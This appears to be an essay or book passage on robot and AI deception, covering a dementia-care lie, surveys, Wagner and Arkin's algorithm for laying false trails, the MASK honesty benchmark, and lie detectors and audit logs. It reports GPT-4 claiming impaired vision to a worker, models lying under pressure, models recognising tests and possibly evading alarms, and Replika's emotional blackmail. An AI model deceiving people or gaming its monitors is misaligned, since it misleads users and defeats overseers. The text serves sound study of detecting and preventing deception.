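*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero et al., 2024) uses a scenario written for a survey, in which Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, lives at home with a robot that does the housework and monitors her mood and vital signs. She asks the robot when her husband, Steven, will be home, having forgotten that he died about three years ago. The robot tells her that he will be home soon. The truth may bring back painful memories, she will probably repeat the question if the robot ignores it, and nobody can ring her doctor every time.

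In *Robot lies in health care*, Matthias (2015) derived four conditions under which a robot may deceive a patient from an analysis of trust and autonomy. The deception must be in the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, not lead to harm, and be transparent. Matthias was writing about robots that mislead people about what the robots can do, such as a conversational system for older people that appears to understand more than it does. Maria's robot misleads her about her husband, so applying Matthias's conditions to it extends them beyond their original purpose.

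The lie probably serves Maria's interests for the next few minutes, because it spares her from hearing of Steven's death as if for the first time. Whether it avoids harm depends on what she does next. She may go back to her tea or refuse to go to bed until he arrives.

It is harder to see how the lie could increase Maria's autonomy. At best it would leave her autonomy unchanged, because she would soon forget the truth and could not use it to plan anything. But if she were deciding whether to move in with her daughter, believing that Steven was on his way could change her decision, and the lie would then take away her control over it. Transparency is also a problem, since the lie cannot comfort Maria if she knows it is a lie. The robot could be transparent only to other people, for instance by recording each lie for her daughter to read.

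On a strict reading, the lie fails two of the four conditions. Defenders could relax them, so that a lie need only leave the patient's autonomy intact and be disclosed to her family. That seems reasonable for someone as ill as Maria, but it removes much of the protection for patients who are less ill. The relaxed version should still rule out lies that get a patient to do something. Sætra reports that Arkin and colleagues suggested a deceptive robot might be better at getting a patient with Alzheimer's to accept a treatment. A patient who takes a tablet because the robot misled her has lost the chance to refuse it, which is more serious than a false belief about who is coming to dinner.

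In Rosero and colleagues' scene, silence and a call to the doctor look impractical, but the robot could also say that Maria must be missing Steven and ask how they met. She might go on believing that he is alive, but the robot would not have told her so, and it would have given her something pleasant to talk about. A robot should try this before saying anything false, although it will not always work. If she asks outright whether he is dead, changing the subject begins to look like paltering.

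### Would the same lie be wrong for a human carer?

Many families and carers would tell Maria the same lie as the robot. Anyone who accepts the lie from them but not from a machine needs an objection specific to machines.

Maria has not agreed to let anyone lie to her about Steven, so lack of consent is as much an objection to a nurse lying as to a robot lying. While she was still well, she could have told her family that she would prefer comfort to the truth once she could no longer remember his death, or that she wanted the truth however often it hurt. A robot could follow either instruction more consistently than a changing staff of carers. Without an instruction, her daughter or a guardian would have to decide what she would have wanted, whether the carer was a robot or a nurse.

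Loss of trust is a stronger objection to the robot. Sætra describes two ways deceptive robots could damage trust. The quicker one is through learning, because people who discover they have been deceived become less willing to trust again. He thinks people whom robots have exploited could also come to trust each other less. The slower one is cultural and evolutionary. People who respond less to social cues would be harder for robots to fool and might therefore do better, so a society could become less trusting over time even if few people noticed the deception.

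The evolutionary part of this is speculative, because robots would have to affect who prospers and has children, and do so for a very long time. The spread of distrust from robots to people is a hypothesis too, and Sætra himself calls for research on it. He also cites findings that well-meant lies increased trust in certain experimental games.

A narrower version of the objection does not depend on harm to trust between people. Maria will not remember the lie, but her daughter, who relies on the robot to tell her whether her mother has eaten, may overhear it. If she does, she will know that the robot says false things convincingly when that keeps the peace. A nurse's lie might make her trust that nurse a little less without giving her reason to doubt other nurses, but the robot's lie gives her reason to doubt every unit of the same model, because they all run the same software. Ronald Arkin,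 the roboticist behind the ethical governor, warns in Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* that unchecked robot deception may leave people unable to trust their own machines.

Shared software also means that one decision about lying applies to thousands of patients. Suppose 10,000 carers each decide whether to tell a patient this kind of lie, and each has an independent 2% chance of misjudging it and doing harm. About 200 patients will be harmed, almost certainly between 150 and 250. If 10,000 robots instead follow a single rule that has a 2% chance of harming every patient, the expected number harmed is still 200, but there is a 98% chance that nobody is harmed and a 2% chance that all 10,000 are.

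Replication therefore makes mistakes rarer but much larger and takes the decision away from people who know the patient, though it does not make each lie worse. It also lets a company try the rule with a few patients first and correct every robot at once if the rule turns out badly. The replication objection supports caution about a general rule, but it has little force against a robot that lies only to patients whose own families and doctors have approved it.

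The last objection concerns the company behind the robot. Woodrow Hartzog, quoted in Stanford CIS's *These are the ways robots deceive us*, says the key question is whom the robot serves, and that a home robot will learn in detail what appeals to the people living there and which of their biases it could exploit. The company benefits when patients are calm and families don't complain. Sætra lists other reasons designers might want robots to deceive. In one experiment, machines that hid what they were from human opponents achieved more cooperation, and in another, a robot that cheated at a game held people's interest better. He concludes that industry self-regulation will probably not be enough.

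Human carers can also benefit from a lie, since a nurse who calms Maria with one gets an easier evening. But the nurse's interest is small and easy to see, while a company could test a hundred versions of the lie and keep the one that reduces calls to its helpline. Under Santa Clara University's guidelines for care robots, manipulation, meaning the use of an older adult as a mere means to one's own ends, is never justified. Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its harmful effects on individuals and society, not only by whether the deceiver benefits, so on their view the company's profit would not by itself make a kind lie wrong. The profit is still a good reason not to let the company decide which lies are kind. One way to check whose interests the robot serves is to see what it does when the kindest response costs money, such as connecting Maria to her daughter for half an hour.

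If a family has good reason to accept this lie from a nurse, they could accept it from a robot too, as long as someone who knows Maria has chosen the lie for her, can read what the robot told her, and can stop it. The lie would then be much like the manager's recording at the hotel, in which a person lies through a machine. A company that programmed its robots to tell the lie to every patient with dementia would have a much weaker defence.

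### What 498 people thought of three deceptions

Rosero and colleagues recruited 498 people online and had each read one of three scenes. One was the lie to Maria. In another, Alex rents a holiday home in an area that has had several robberies, and a housekeeping robot secretly films while it cleans. In the third, a robot working in a shop helps a colleague, Anita, carry a large couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow, although it cannot feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her instead.

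The scenes match Danaher's three kinds of deception, about the world outside, a hidden capacity and an inner state the robot lacks.

| Scene | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called the robot's behaviour deceptive | Said nobody else in the scene was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% | 79% |
| Hidden camera | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% | 20% |
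| Feigned pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% | 75% |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned pain, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigned pain. So they did not treat deception as wrong in itself. Summarising the finding in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, Brewer Gillham (2024) writes that a lie about the world to spare someone pain was acceptable. That is true only on average, because people disagreed widely about the lie to Maria, with a standard deviation of about 59 points.

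When Rosero and colleagues asked participants how they would justify the robot's behaviour, 98 people defended the lie to Maria as preventing harm or sparing her feelings, and only 10 said nothing could justify it. For the camera, 38 people suggested it was there for security or to check the quality of the cleaning, while 58 found it unjustifiable. People were more evenly divided on the feigned pain, for which 45 mentioned reasons such as bonding with colleagues and 38 saw no justification. But asking "How would you justify what the robot did?" prompts people to offer a justification, so these counts probably make the robots look easier to defend than people found them.

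Participants also said whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, which is slightly different from saying who was to blame. In the camera scene, 111 people named the owner or manager of the house, and only 16 named the programmer or the robot's creator. Participants therefore named the person who put the robot in the house far more often than the designers mentioned in the paper's abstract. In the scene with Maria, 36 people named a programmer or developer, and four named her family or whoever had supplied the robot.

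The three scenes differ in too many ways to show that people care about Danaher's categories. The lie to Maria is meant to help the person who hears it, while the camera serves the owner at the guest's expense and the robot's complaints leave another worker carrying the couch. People may simply approve of deception that helps the person deceived. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of deception appeared in only one scene. A better test would add a robot that pretends to be tired so that an exhausted colleague takes a rest, and one that lies about the weather to save its company the trouble of a walk. It is also somewhat unclear what people were rating, since only 60% to 72% of participants in each group clearly named the deceptive behaviour when asked which one they had been thinking of.

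Designers can learn from surveys like this one what people expect of robots, and so which deceptions they would resent if they found out. The surveys are most useful where people disapprove. Since respondents disapproved so strongly of the hidden camera, the owner of a rented house could hardly claim that guests would not mind one. Guests might object even if they had signed an agreement. Rosero and colleagues mention a case in which test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner took pictures of people in their homes, including someone on the toilet, and the images ended up on social media. The reports caused an outcry even though the company said that the people had agreed to the collection of images.

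Approval is a weaker guide to what robots should be allowed to do. The participants, whose average age was 37, were judging a lie to somebody else, in a story that described the truth as painful and mentioned no honest way to comfort her. Strangers cannot consent for Maria, even if most of them agree. Asking participants whether they would want a robot to lie to them if they developed the disease might have produced different answers. Those answers would be better evidence of what patients would choose, although each patient could still choose differently.

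### Asking language models whether a robot should lie

Robots increasingly take their plans from language models, so the advice these models give about lying could affect what robots do. In *What Should a Robot Do?*, a study led from Georgia Tech, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) compared advice from 82 people with advice from six models available in 2023. They were interested partly because of an earlier test in which GPT-4 needed a worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision.

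Rogers and colleagues presented respondents with four scenes. In the two high-risk scenes, a robot helps an older adult sort pills or teaches a child to swim. In the two low-risk scenes, it plays a game with an older adult or a child. Respondents said whether the robot should give false information, overlook a broken rule or lose on purpose, and explained why. The scenes varied in details such as whether the child was calm or frustrated.

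When the risk was high, most people opposed deception, as did all the models that answered except GPT-3.5, which allowed it in one version of the swimming lesson. People accepted deception more readily in games, especially when the other player was frustrated. In the game with the older adult, 39% gave explanations that implied the robot could always deceive, and another 32% said it depended. GPT-4 also accepted losing on purpose, but the other models that answered mostly insisted on fair play.

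Rogers and colleagues worry that robots that miss such social subtleties could be rejected or cause unintended harm. They also note that some people would consider it safer for a model to be stricter than humans about lying. A robot that won't let a child win could be tiresome, but a model that learns to lie when the stakes seem low will sometimes misjudge them. An older player may also feel insulted to learn that the robot has been losing on purpose, an objection raised in two of the models' responses.

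The study measured how often each model agreed with the human majority, which is a poor test of good advice when the majority is slim. GPT-4 disagreed with the majority twice, both times over whether the robot should lose on purpose after a child makes a bad move. 54% of people were against losing in one case and 52% in the other. With 82 respondents, neither figure differs reliably from an even split, so GPT-4 hardly departed from human opinion. Rogers and colleagues also gave each scene to each model only once, although a model can answer the same question differently another time. Claude declined to answer about the child's swimming lesson, and another model, Coral, declined to answer anything.

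Developers have since replaced all six models, so the results are weak evidence of what current models would advise. Refusals in text were a poor guide to behaviour in the robot-arm experiments of 2026, so a model that advises against lying might still lie when it controls a robot.

### Apologising for a lie

Rogers and Webber had already worked with Ayanna Howard on *Lying about lying* (2023), which examined different ways for a robot to repair trust after someone has caught it lying. Malle and Phillips found that a robot can win back some trust and reduce blame by justifying its behaviour after breaking other kinds of norm. Rosero and colleagues cite this work and suggest testing whether the same is true of deception. Participants in their own survey came up with the justifications, and people might believe a robot less if it offered those reasons itself just after lying.

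An apology is no use to Maria, because to apologise for its lie the robot would have to tell her that Steven is dead. An apology could matter to her daughter, and the robot might admit to her that it told her mother something false, explain why, and ask whether it should do so again. If the daughter says no, the robot has to stop, or its apology will have misled her as well. Even an apology that restores the daughter's trust could leave her worse off if the software still allows the robot to lie to her.

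## Can a robot be designed not to deceive deliberately?

Any robot can mislead people by accident, so no designer can promise that a robot will never cause a false belief. It is more realistic to promise that a robot will never deceive deliberately. Engineers have built robots that deceive, and how those robots work shows what this promise must rule out.

### A robot that leaves a false trail

In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) imagine a valuable robot at a military base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot can hide in one of three corridors, and an enemy soldier will search only one.

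The robot first works out whether deception would be worthwhile. It draws up a table showing how good each combination of hiding place and search location would be for itself and for the soldier. From this it calculates how much its result depends on what the soldier does, and how far their interests agree, from 1 for teammates to −1 for opponents. It deceives only if the dependence is high (above 0.49 in one set of examples) and the agreement is low (below −0.33). When Wagner and Arkin generated 1,000 tables at random, 19.1% met the conditions.

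The robot then calculates which false belief to give the soldier. Suppose it will hide on the left, and finding it is worth 10 to him while missing it is worth −10. The robot subtracts 20 from the value of searching the left corridor and adds 20 to the value of searching the others, so that the left looks like the wrong choice. It can leave heat, sounds or tracks in any corridor, and it uses a model of the soldier to predict what he would conclude from each signal. In one worked example, all three signals on the right give a 93% probability that he will search there. The robot produces the signal predicted to bring him closest to the intended belief, then hides in a different corridor.

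In simulations with a second robot as the seeker, the hider escaped 78% of the time when it had no information about the seeker's sensors and 95% of the time when it had full information. A seeker without sensors, which could only guess, missed the hider about 66% of the time.

Wagner and Arkin also ran the experiment with small wheeled robots. Coloured markers lined the routes to the hiding places, and the hider had learned which ones it tended to knock over on each route. To deceive the seeker, it drove towards one hiding place, leaving a trail of knocked-over markers, and then turned off to another. The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials, hardly more than the 13 or so expected from guessing. The evidence is stronger in the 13 trials where the hider left the trail it intended. The seeker was fooled in all of them, and a guessing seeker would do that badly only about once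 in 200 attempts. All five of the hider's failures were among the seven trials where it left the wrong trail.

Wagner and Arkin's robot checks for a conflict of interest because they define deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. Wagner's *Lies and Deception* therefore counts white lies, which benefit the hearer, as lies but not as deception. On that definition, a robot that tells Maria her dead husband will be home soon does not deceive her. But it could still follow the rest of the procedure by predicting what she will believe and choosing its words to produce a belief that its own records contradict. So a robot can deceive deliberately without a conflict of interest, although such a conflict would give it a motive.

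### What the rule forbids

A designer can state the rule against deliberate deception without mentioning conflict or benefit: the robot must never choose an act because it expects the act to produce a false belief.

An act here can be a statement, a question, a gesture or a silence. A belief counts as false if it is false according to the robot's own information, so the robot can make an honest mistake without breaking the rule, but it breaks the rule if it tells a lie that turns out to be true.

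One can test whether the robot selected an act because of the false belief by asking what it would have done if the act had not produced that belief. The hiding robot would not have laid the trail if nobody was going to follow it. But suppose it had driven to the centre corridor to collect a tool, leaving muddy tracks, before hiding on the left. It would have made those tracks even if the soldier were blind, so it would not have broken the rule, even if it had foreseen his mistake.

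The rule against deliberate deception does not require a robot to keep people informed. If a care robot hands over contaminated tablets without warning because nobody programmed it to give warnings, it has not deceived anyone deliberately, so designers need to add a separate duty to warn. The rule also permits a robot to perform a puppet show about a dragon, because the robot does not expect the audience to believe the dragon is real. It forbids misdirecting a murderer, so anyone who wants an exception for that case has to write it in and decide when it applies.

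### A formal definition

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors developed a mathematical definition of deception in "Honesty Is the Best Policy". Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and use it in software. It concerns a signaller *S*, a target *T* and a proposition φ, and has three parts:

- **Belief.** *T* believes φ if *T* acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
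- **Intention.** *S* intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, *S* would be willing to switch to the other policy.
- **Deception.** *S* deceives *T* about φ if *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *T* has a false belief about φ, and *S* does not believe φ.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The definitions refer only to behaviour, so in principle an engineer can apply them to a language model without understanding its internal workings.

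Take the hotel robot that chooses its words by predicting how guests will react. The manager is in her office and busy until four, and the robot's goal is to keep people from disturbing her. With the same invented figures as before, its options are:

| Reply | Chance that the guest knocks | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "She is in" | 60% | Allowed |
| "She is busy until four" | 15% | Allowed |
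| "She is out" | 2% | Removed |

Let φ be "the manager is out", which is false. When the robot tells a guest "She is out", he leaves, as he would if he had watched her drive away. If he had seen her at her desk, he might have knocked. He therefore believes φ. The robot does not believe φ, since it sends a courier up to her office for a signature. It intentionally causes the guest to leave, because if he were certain to leave whatever it said, it would have no reason to prefer "She is out" to "She is busy until four".

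All three conditions hold, so the rule removes the reply. The robot then chooses "She is busy until four", which is true but still influences the guest. With this reply, the manager gets about 13 more knocks for every 100 guests.

The formal definition doesn't exactly match the rule. A guest too shy to knock would leave whether the manager was in or out, so by this definition he has no belief about where she is. The robot therefore cannot deceive him, even though he leaves thinking she is out.

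The definition also does not require *S* to cause the false belief. Suppose a guest has read on an old web page that the manager's assistant telephones every visitor. When the robot truthfully says that the manager is busy, he goes home to wait for the call. The robot has a record that the manager has no assistant, and it wanted the guest to leave, so all three conditions hold although the robot said nothing misleading. Designers who use the definition should add that *S*'s act must produce or sustain the false belief.

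### Checking statements and removing rewards

The easiest way to enforce the rule is to check every statement against the robot's records before the robot speaks. A program like Arkin and colleagues' ethical governor, which can replace a forbidden response with an acceptable one or suppress it, could stop the hotel robot from saying that the manager is out.

But if she left at noon and came back at one, the robot could still mislead the guest by truthfully saying "She went out at noon", asking whether the guest would like to leave a message for her return, or pointing at the front door. In Wagner's human example of the problem, a thief accused of taking one item truthfully denies it while hiding that he took another. A statement check also misses claims about things the robot has no records of, such as an invented telephone call from a resident's daughter. Requiring a supporting record for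 every claim would prevent such inventions, but it would also prevent much harmless conversation.

A better check would use the robot's model of the listener to predict what he will believe, and compare that with the records. If the model is accurate, this could catch misleading truths and gestures as well as false statements. It would also block some innocent acts, such as driving to the centre corridor for a tool.

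Designers can instead remove whatever the robot gains by deceiving. Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in very simple games. In one game, a signaller is strong nine times in ten, and an opponent who cannot see its strength decides whether to attack. The signaller scores 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak signaller means retreating. Because the opponent attacks only when the signaller retreats, a weak signaller scores 2 by pretending to be strong and 1 by retreating honestly, so it learns to bluff under ordinary training.

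A method called path-specific objectives cuts the link between the signal and the opponent's decision during training. Bluffing then brings no reward, and the weak signaller learns to retreat. But the method also removes any reason to tell people useful things. In another game, the signaller could score only by influencing which of three numbers its partner bet on, so it learned nothing once the link was cut. Training a hotel robot this way would remove its reason to lie about the manager, along with its reason to warn a guest that the lift was broken.

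Shielding is more selective. The signaller starts with a policy known to be honest, and the software tests each possible improvement for deception before accepting it. In the number game, an unshielded signaller learned to name the right number except in the one case in ten when lying brought a higher reward. Its partner still did best by believing it, so people may also have good reason to keep trusting a robot that lies to them one time in ten. With the shield, the signaller learned the best honest policy.

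Sahbane and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Each game lasts one move, and the other player never changes strategy. The software checks every possible situation, which it could not do in a hotel. Shielding also needs an honest policy to start from.

A designer could use a narrower method and score each reply only by the effect it would have on a guest who already knew where the manager was. Such a guest would ignore "She is out" and knock 60% of the time, but would knock only 15% of the time after hearing "She is busy until four." The robot would then have no incentive to lie about where the manager is, but would still have an incentive to say that she is busy. The method covers only the facts that the designer thinks to include, so the robot might still mislead the guest about something else.

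Wagner describes another option, an altruistic robot that bases its decisions on its partner's outcomes instead of its own. It would have no selfish reason to deceive anyone, though it could still tell Maria a kind lie.

### Training for honesty and testing the result

Developers can also train a language model to be honest, but need a way to tell whether the training worked. Accuracy tests are not enough, because a model that knows more facts scores higher whether or not it would lie about them.

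*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what models say under pressure with what they say when they have no reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about the claim neutrally three times, with two further questions for yes-or-no claims, to see whether its answers are consistent. In a separate conversation, they give the model a reason to say something false. They count its statement as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, but not if the statement is evasive or its neutral answers were inconsistent.

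*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure MASK uses. In one, which closely resembles the hotel case, the model's private instructions contain the facts but encourage it to tell the user a different story. Others include asking the model to stand by its own earlier falsehood, invent statistics, or continue a draft that contains false claims.

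In early 2025, Ren and colleagues listed lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive or lacked a clear belief in at least 27%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. The figures are approximate, since the automatic scoring agreed with human labels in 86.4% of the 150 cases the researchers checked.

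Later scores are better, with Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking avoiding lying 95% of the time according to the forum post *smarter models lie less*. The post criticises the published ranking for counting everything except a lie as a success, so a model can improve its score just by becoming evasive. It also warns that a sufficiently capable model could recognise a test and pretend to be honest. Developers have since replaced this model too. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* announces a five-week project by one person to repeat the test on newer models.

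Developers' own reports carry similar cautions. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a week after publication, to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on whether the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring. The card also covers "metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning considers how it will be graded. A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded may behave differently in a robot working at a reception desk.

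Ren and colleagues tried two remedies on two older Llama 2 models. Both made the models more honest, but neither stopped the lying. Adding an instruction to be honest raised honesty by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger. For the other remedy, the researchers gave a model the same input with an honest prompt and a dishonest one, recorded how its internal activity differed, and trained it to shift towards the honest pattern. This raised honesty by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger.

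MASK also measures only explicit falsehoods. A model that had learned to mislead people with true statements, or by leaving things out, could still score well. Training a model to improve its score could therefore replace lies with subtler deception, unless developers test for that too.

### Internal states and logs

Researchers have found patterns inside some models that separate true statements from false ones. A monitor could use these patterns to raise an alarm when a robot says something that its internal activity indicates is false. It could catch a lie on a subject that the robot's written records do not cover. But it would miss "She went out at noon", because the statement is true, and it might miss an invented telephone call if the model had no information about whether the call took place. It could also miss gestures, because in many robots a separate model controls the movements.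 Developers would have to be careful about training a model until the alarm stopped, since the model might learn to avoid the alarm rather than to be honest.

A log can catch deceptions that each of these checks would miss. If the hotel robot tells a guest at 3:05 that the manager is out and sends a courier up to the manager at 3:07, an auditor who reads both entries can see the contradiction. The log should include the information the robot had, what it predicted the guest would believe, the replies it considered and its movements. The auditor could then rerun the scene with a guest who has just seen the manager, to check whether the robot drops the excuse.

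An auditor can also ask the model whether what it said was true. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o after it had answered under pressure, first taking it out of its assigned role. Its replies matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or clearly a lie. This test takes little effort, but it is not reliable because the model may stay in its role.

Auditing a robot's log can reveal a deception only after someone has believed it, and the explanation a language model generates for an action does not always match what caused it. In a home, a complete log is also a detailed record of the family's life, which could do more harm than the lies it exposes. The robot could store its log locally, delete it after a short time and let the family decide who reads it.

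How far designers can guarantee that a robot will not deceive deliberately depends on how it makes decisions. If it explicitly predicts what people will believe and scores its options, designers can remove the reward for causing false beliefs about the subjects they have listed, and inspect the program to check. If it runs on a language model, they can make deliberate deception less frequent and easier to detect, but these methods cannot rule it out.

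### From honest text to honest robots

MASK tests models only in text. In the robot-arm experiments of 2026, models refused far fewer harmful requests when they controlled the arm than in conversation. This suggests that a good MASK score is a weak guarantee of a model's honesty when it controls a robot, although the experiments measured refusal, not honesty, and so don't show that the same models would lie more in that role.

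Researchers could adapt the test by inferring the robot's beliefs from its actions. For example, they could ask a hotel robot to deliver a parcel to the manager and see where it goes. In a separate trial, they could tell it to keep guests away from her, record its words and gestures, and ask the guests afterwards where they thought she was. Comparing the guests' answers with the parcel's destination would reveal misleading truths and gestures as well as lies. To rule out accidental deception, the researchers would also have to vary what the guests had already seen.

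### Saying "I can't" instead of "I won't"

If a contractor orders his robot to pull a board off the neighbour's fence, the rule forbids the robot from falsely claiming that its gripper is broken. That excuse could also waste his time, since he might try to repair the gripper or repeat the order the next day. The robot can still say "I won't take that board, because it belongs to your neighbour", or just "I won't do that".

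"I can't do that" is less clear. If the manufacturer has made the robot incapable of obeying such orders, the sentence is true, but the contractor may think something is broken. A robot that chose those words to make him think so would be deceiving him with a true statement. "I'm not allowed to do that" would avoid the misunderstanding.

The gripper might also really be jammed. If the robot mentions only the gripper to hide its moral objection from the contractor, it breaks the rule even though everything it says is true.

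Designers can prevent a robot from giving most false reasons for refusing by linking its explanation to the check that the request failed. Briggs and Scheutz's five tests distinguish a robot that is physically unable to do something from one that objects to it. The speech software could take its explanation directly from the test result, so that the robot never reported a moral refusal as a mechanical fault. A robot whose refusals come straight from a language model has no record of a failed check. It can still say that it is refusing, even if its explanation is unreliable.

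### Keeping a confidence

Suppose a man asks a hotel robot whether Anna Berg is staying there. She is, but she has asked the hotel not to tell anyone. A rule against deliberate deception forbids the robot to answer "No" or "I don't know", because it would be choosing either answer to give him a false belief. The rule allows "I don't discuss guests", which only leaves him uncertain.

This protects her only if the robot gives the same reply about people who are not staying at the hotel. Suppose the man thinks there is a 30% chance that she is there. If the robot gives this reply about everyone, he learns nothing from it and the chance remains 30%. But if it always gives the reply about guests and only one time in ten about other people, the chance rises to

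0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1),

or about 81%.

The hotel therefore has to decide in advance what the robot will keep confidential. If the robot has answered such questions freely for months, declining to answer about one guest would reveal that she is there, so it could protect her only by lying. To avoid inconveniencing families and friends, the hotel could let guests choose to have the robot confirm that they are there. The robot would give the standard reply about everyone else, whether or not they were staying at the hotel.

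A robot that keeps confidences would often evade questions in a test like MASK. MASK reasonably does not count evasion as lying, but a ranking that treats evasion as a success cannot distinguish a robot that protects a guest's privacy from one that avoids every difficult question. Separate figures for honesty, evasion and lying would be more useful to a buyer.

### A robot that looks hurt

A toy robot lowers its head whenever a child stops playing with it. An animator designed the movement, and a simple program triggers it without predicting what the child will think. The robot has not broken the rule against deliberate deception, even if the child believes that it is sad.

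Suppose that a later version learns that lowering its head makes children play for longer. To decide whether this is deliberate deception, its makers could test whether the movement has the same effect on children who know that the robot feels nothing. If those children also play for longer, perhaps because they find the movement funny, the effect does not depend on a false belief. If the movement works only on children who think they have hurt the robot's feelings, a robot that learned it for its effect is deceiving them in the behavioural sense that Sahbane and colleagues use. A stricter definition, under which the robot must also represent what the child believes, would not count this as deliberate deception. The behavioural definition is safer for children because it also covers robots too simple to represent beliefs.

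### The designer's deception and what disclosure can add

The animator may have chosen the lowered head so that children would think the robot was sad. The rule does not cover this choice, because it restricts only what the robot selects, and people choose its face, voice, scripted movements and goals.

Babel and colleagues report that some designers exploit such impressions. They cite research in which the companion chatbot Replika used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and to sell them upgrades. They add that many designers regard humanlike features as "nice to have" and do not consider how these features affect users.

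We can apply the same test to the company by asking whether it would have chosen the lowered head if no child believed the robot was sad. The company could find out by telling half the families in a trial that the movement is an animation and the robot has no feelings, and making sure the children understand. If the movement prolongs play only in the other half, its effect depends on the false belief.

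Disclosure helps most when it corrects the particular belief a feature encourages. Someone who hears "I am just a robot" does not learn that the camera keeps recording when the robot closes its eyes, or who receives the pictures. Babel and colleagues mention a proposal by Tarsney that AI systems should disclose the model version, the prompt and the unedited output. A guest who could read the hotel robot's instructions would learn that its job was to keep him away from the manager. But the hotel would have to remove confidential details first, and few guests would read the rest, so a short notice of the robot's goal might help more people.

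Even a clear notice may not be enough. Babel and colleagues cite an argument by Marchegiani that people can misapply social norms to a chatbot even when they know what it is. They also cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can be an effective tutor or companion if it openly denies having goals of its own. If a robot tutor helps a child only while the child believes that it cares, the parents should know that before they buy it. They will also have to decide when to tell the child the truth, which Babel and colleagues call the problem of a "Santa Claus AI", and the child may become more attached the longer they wait.

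A company can check whether people have understood whatever the law requires it to disclose about a robot. A week after delivery, the company could ask them what the robot records, whom it serves and whether it feels anything. If many of them answer wrongly, the company should change the notice or the feature that misleads them.

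## Who decides a robot's ethical standards?

A family buys a home robot that does chores, helps with homework and talks to whoever is in the room. The father owns it. His fifteen-year-old daughter, Nina, has started coming home late and saying little. He tells the robot to listen when she talks to it or to her friends, and to report to him every evening without letting her know.

Three questions need separate answers: which standard is correct (here, whether it is wrong to report secretly on a fifteen-year-old), who has the authority to set the standard for this robot, and who can change its behaviour in practice. The father might have the right to decide and still decide badly. A hacker might be able to change the settings but would have no right to, even if the change were an improvement.

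A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, there is a fact about whether the father's plan wrongs Nina, but knowing that fact does not give anyone the right to enforce it. A neighbour who is a better judge of parenting still has no right to reprogram the family's robot. The realist therefore also needs to explain who has the right to decide. She might say that there are moral facts about this too, or she might favour whichever procedure is most likely to reach the right answer and correct its own mistakes.

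A relativist holds that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or a person. If the standards are a society's, she would ask who that society thinks should make decisions for children. This works less well when a company in one country sells the robot to a family in another and the family members disagree, because relativism alone does not determine whose standards count. It also does not automatically make the father right, because his society may reject what he is doing.

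The two views differ most over a society in which everybody approves of secret reporting. The realist can say that everybody there is mistaken, but the relativist can say so only by the standards of some other society. Neither view determines who should set the standards for Nina's robot, so it makes sense to compare the candidates by what they know, what right they have to decide and who can hold them to account.

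### Six candidates for one decision

The answers below are guesses at what each candidate would probably decide.

| Who decides | Likely answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Offer reports that Nina can also see | Does not know the family, and the parent is its customer |
| Owner (the father) | Report everything secretly | Does not have to answer to Nina |
| User (Nina) | Report nothing, or only emergencies | May underestimate a danger |
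| Profession | Keep her confidence unless she is in serious danger | Has little power over companies that ignore its advice |
| Legislature | Set one rule for all families | Acts slowly and cannot examine each case |
| Affected public | Divided | Knows little about this family, and nobody is answerable for the result |

The developer knows how often the robot mishears a joke as a confession. The father knows whether it is unusual for Nina to come home late, and he is responsible for her safety. But if he is violent, which the robot may have no way to tell, its reports will help him control her. Nina knows what she would lose if she could not talk freely at home, though she also has an interest in hiding things. The affected public includes her friends, whom the robot would record even though they do not live there. A legislature can protect Nina and her friends, and voters can remove its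 members, but at fifteen Nina generally cannot vote.

Much of the disagreement is about the secrecy rather than the reporting. If the robot may not deliberately deceive anyone, it cannot fully carry out the father's instruction, because it could not answer "no" if Nina asked whether it told him what she said. Declining to answer would also make her suspicious, unless robots in every home declined to answer that question.

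An open arrangement would avoid this problem. Nina could know from the first day that the robot will alert her father if it judges that her life is in danger, and will otherwise keep what she says private. She might then confide in it less. If real emergencies are rare, many alerts would be mistaken, as with refusals.

Openness is hardest to defend when the father has evidence that an adult is grooming her online, because she might move the conversation elsewhere if she knew about the monitoring. But a father who only wants control could also claim to have such evidence, so someone outside the family, such as a court, should have to approve any secret monitoring.

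It seems best to divide the authority. A legislature would set limits that the owner cannot remove, and the developer would build them in. The father would choose among the remaining options, and Nina would know what he had chosen.

### British principles and voluntary standards

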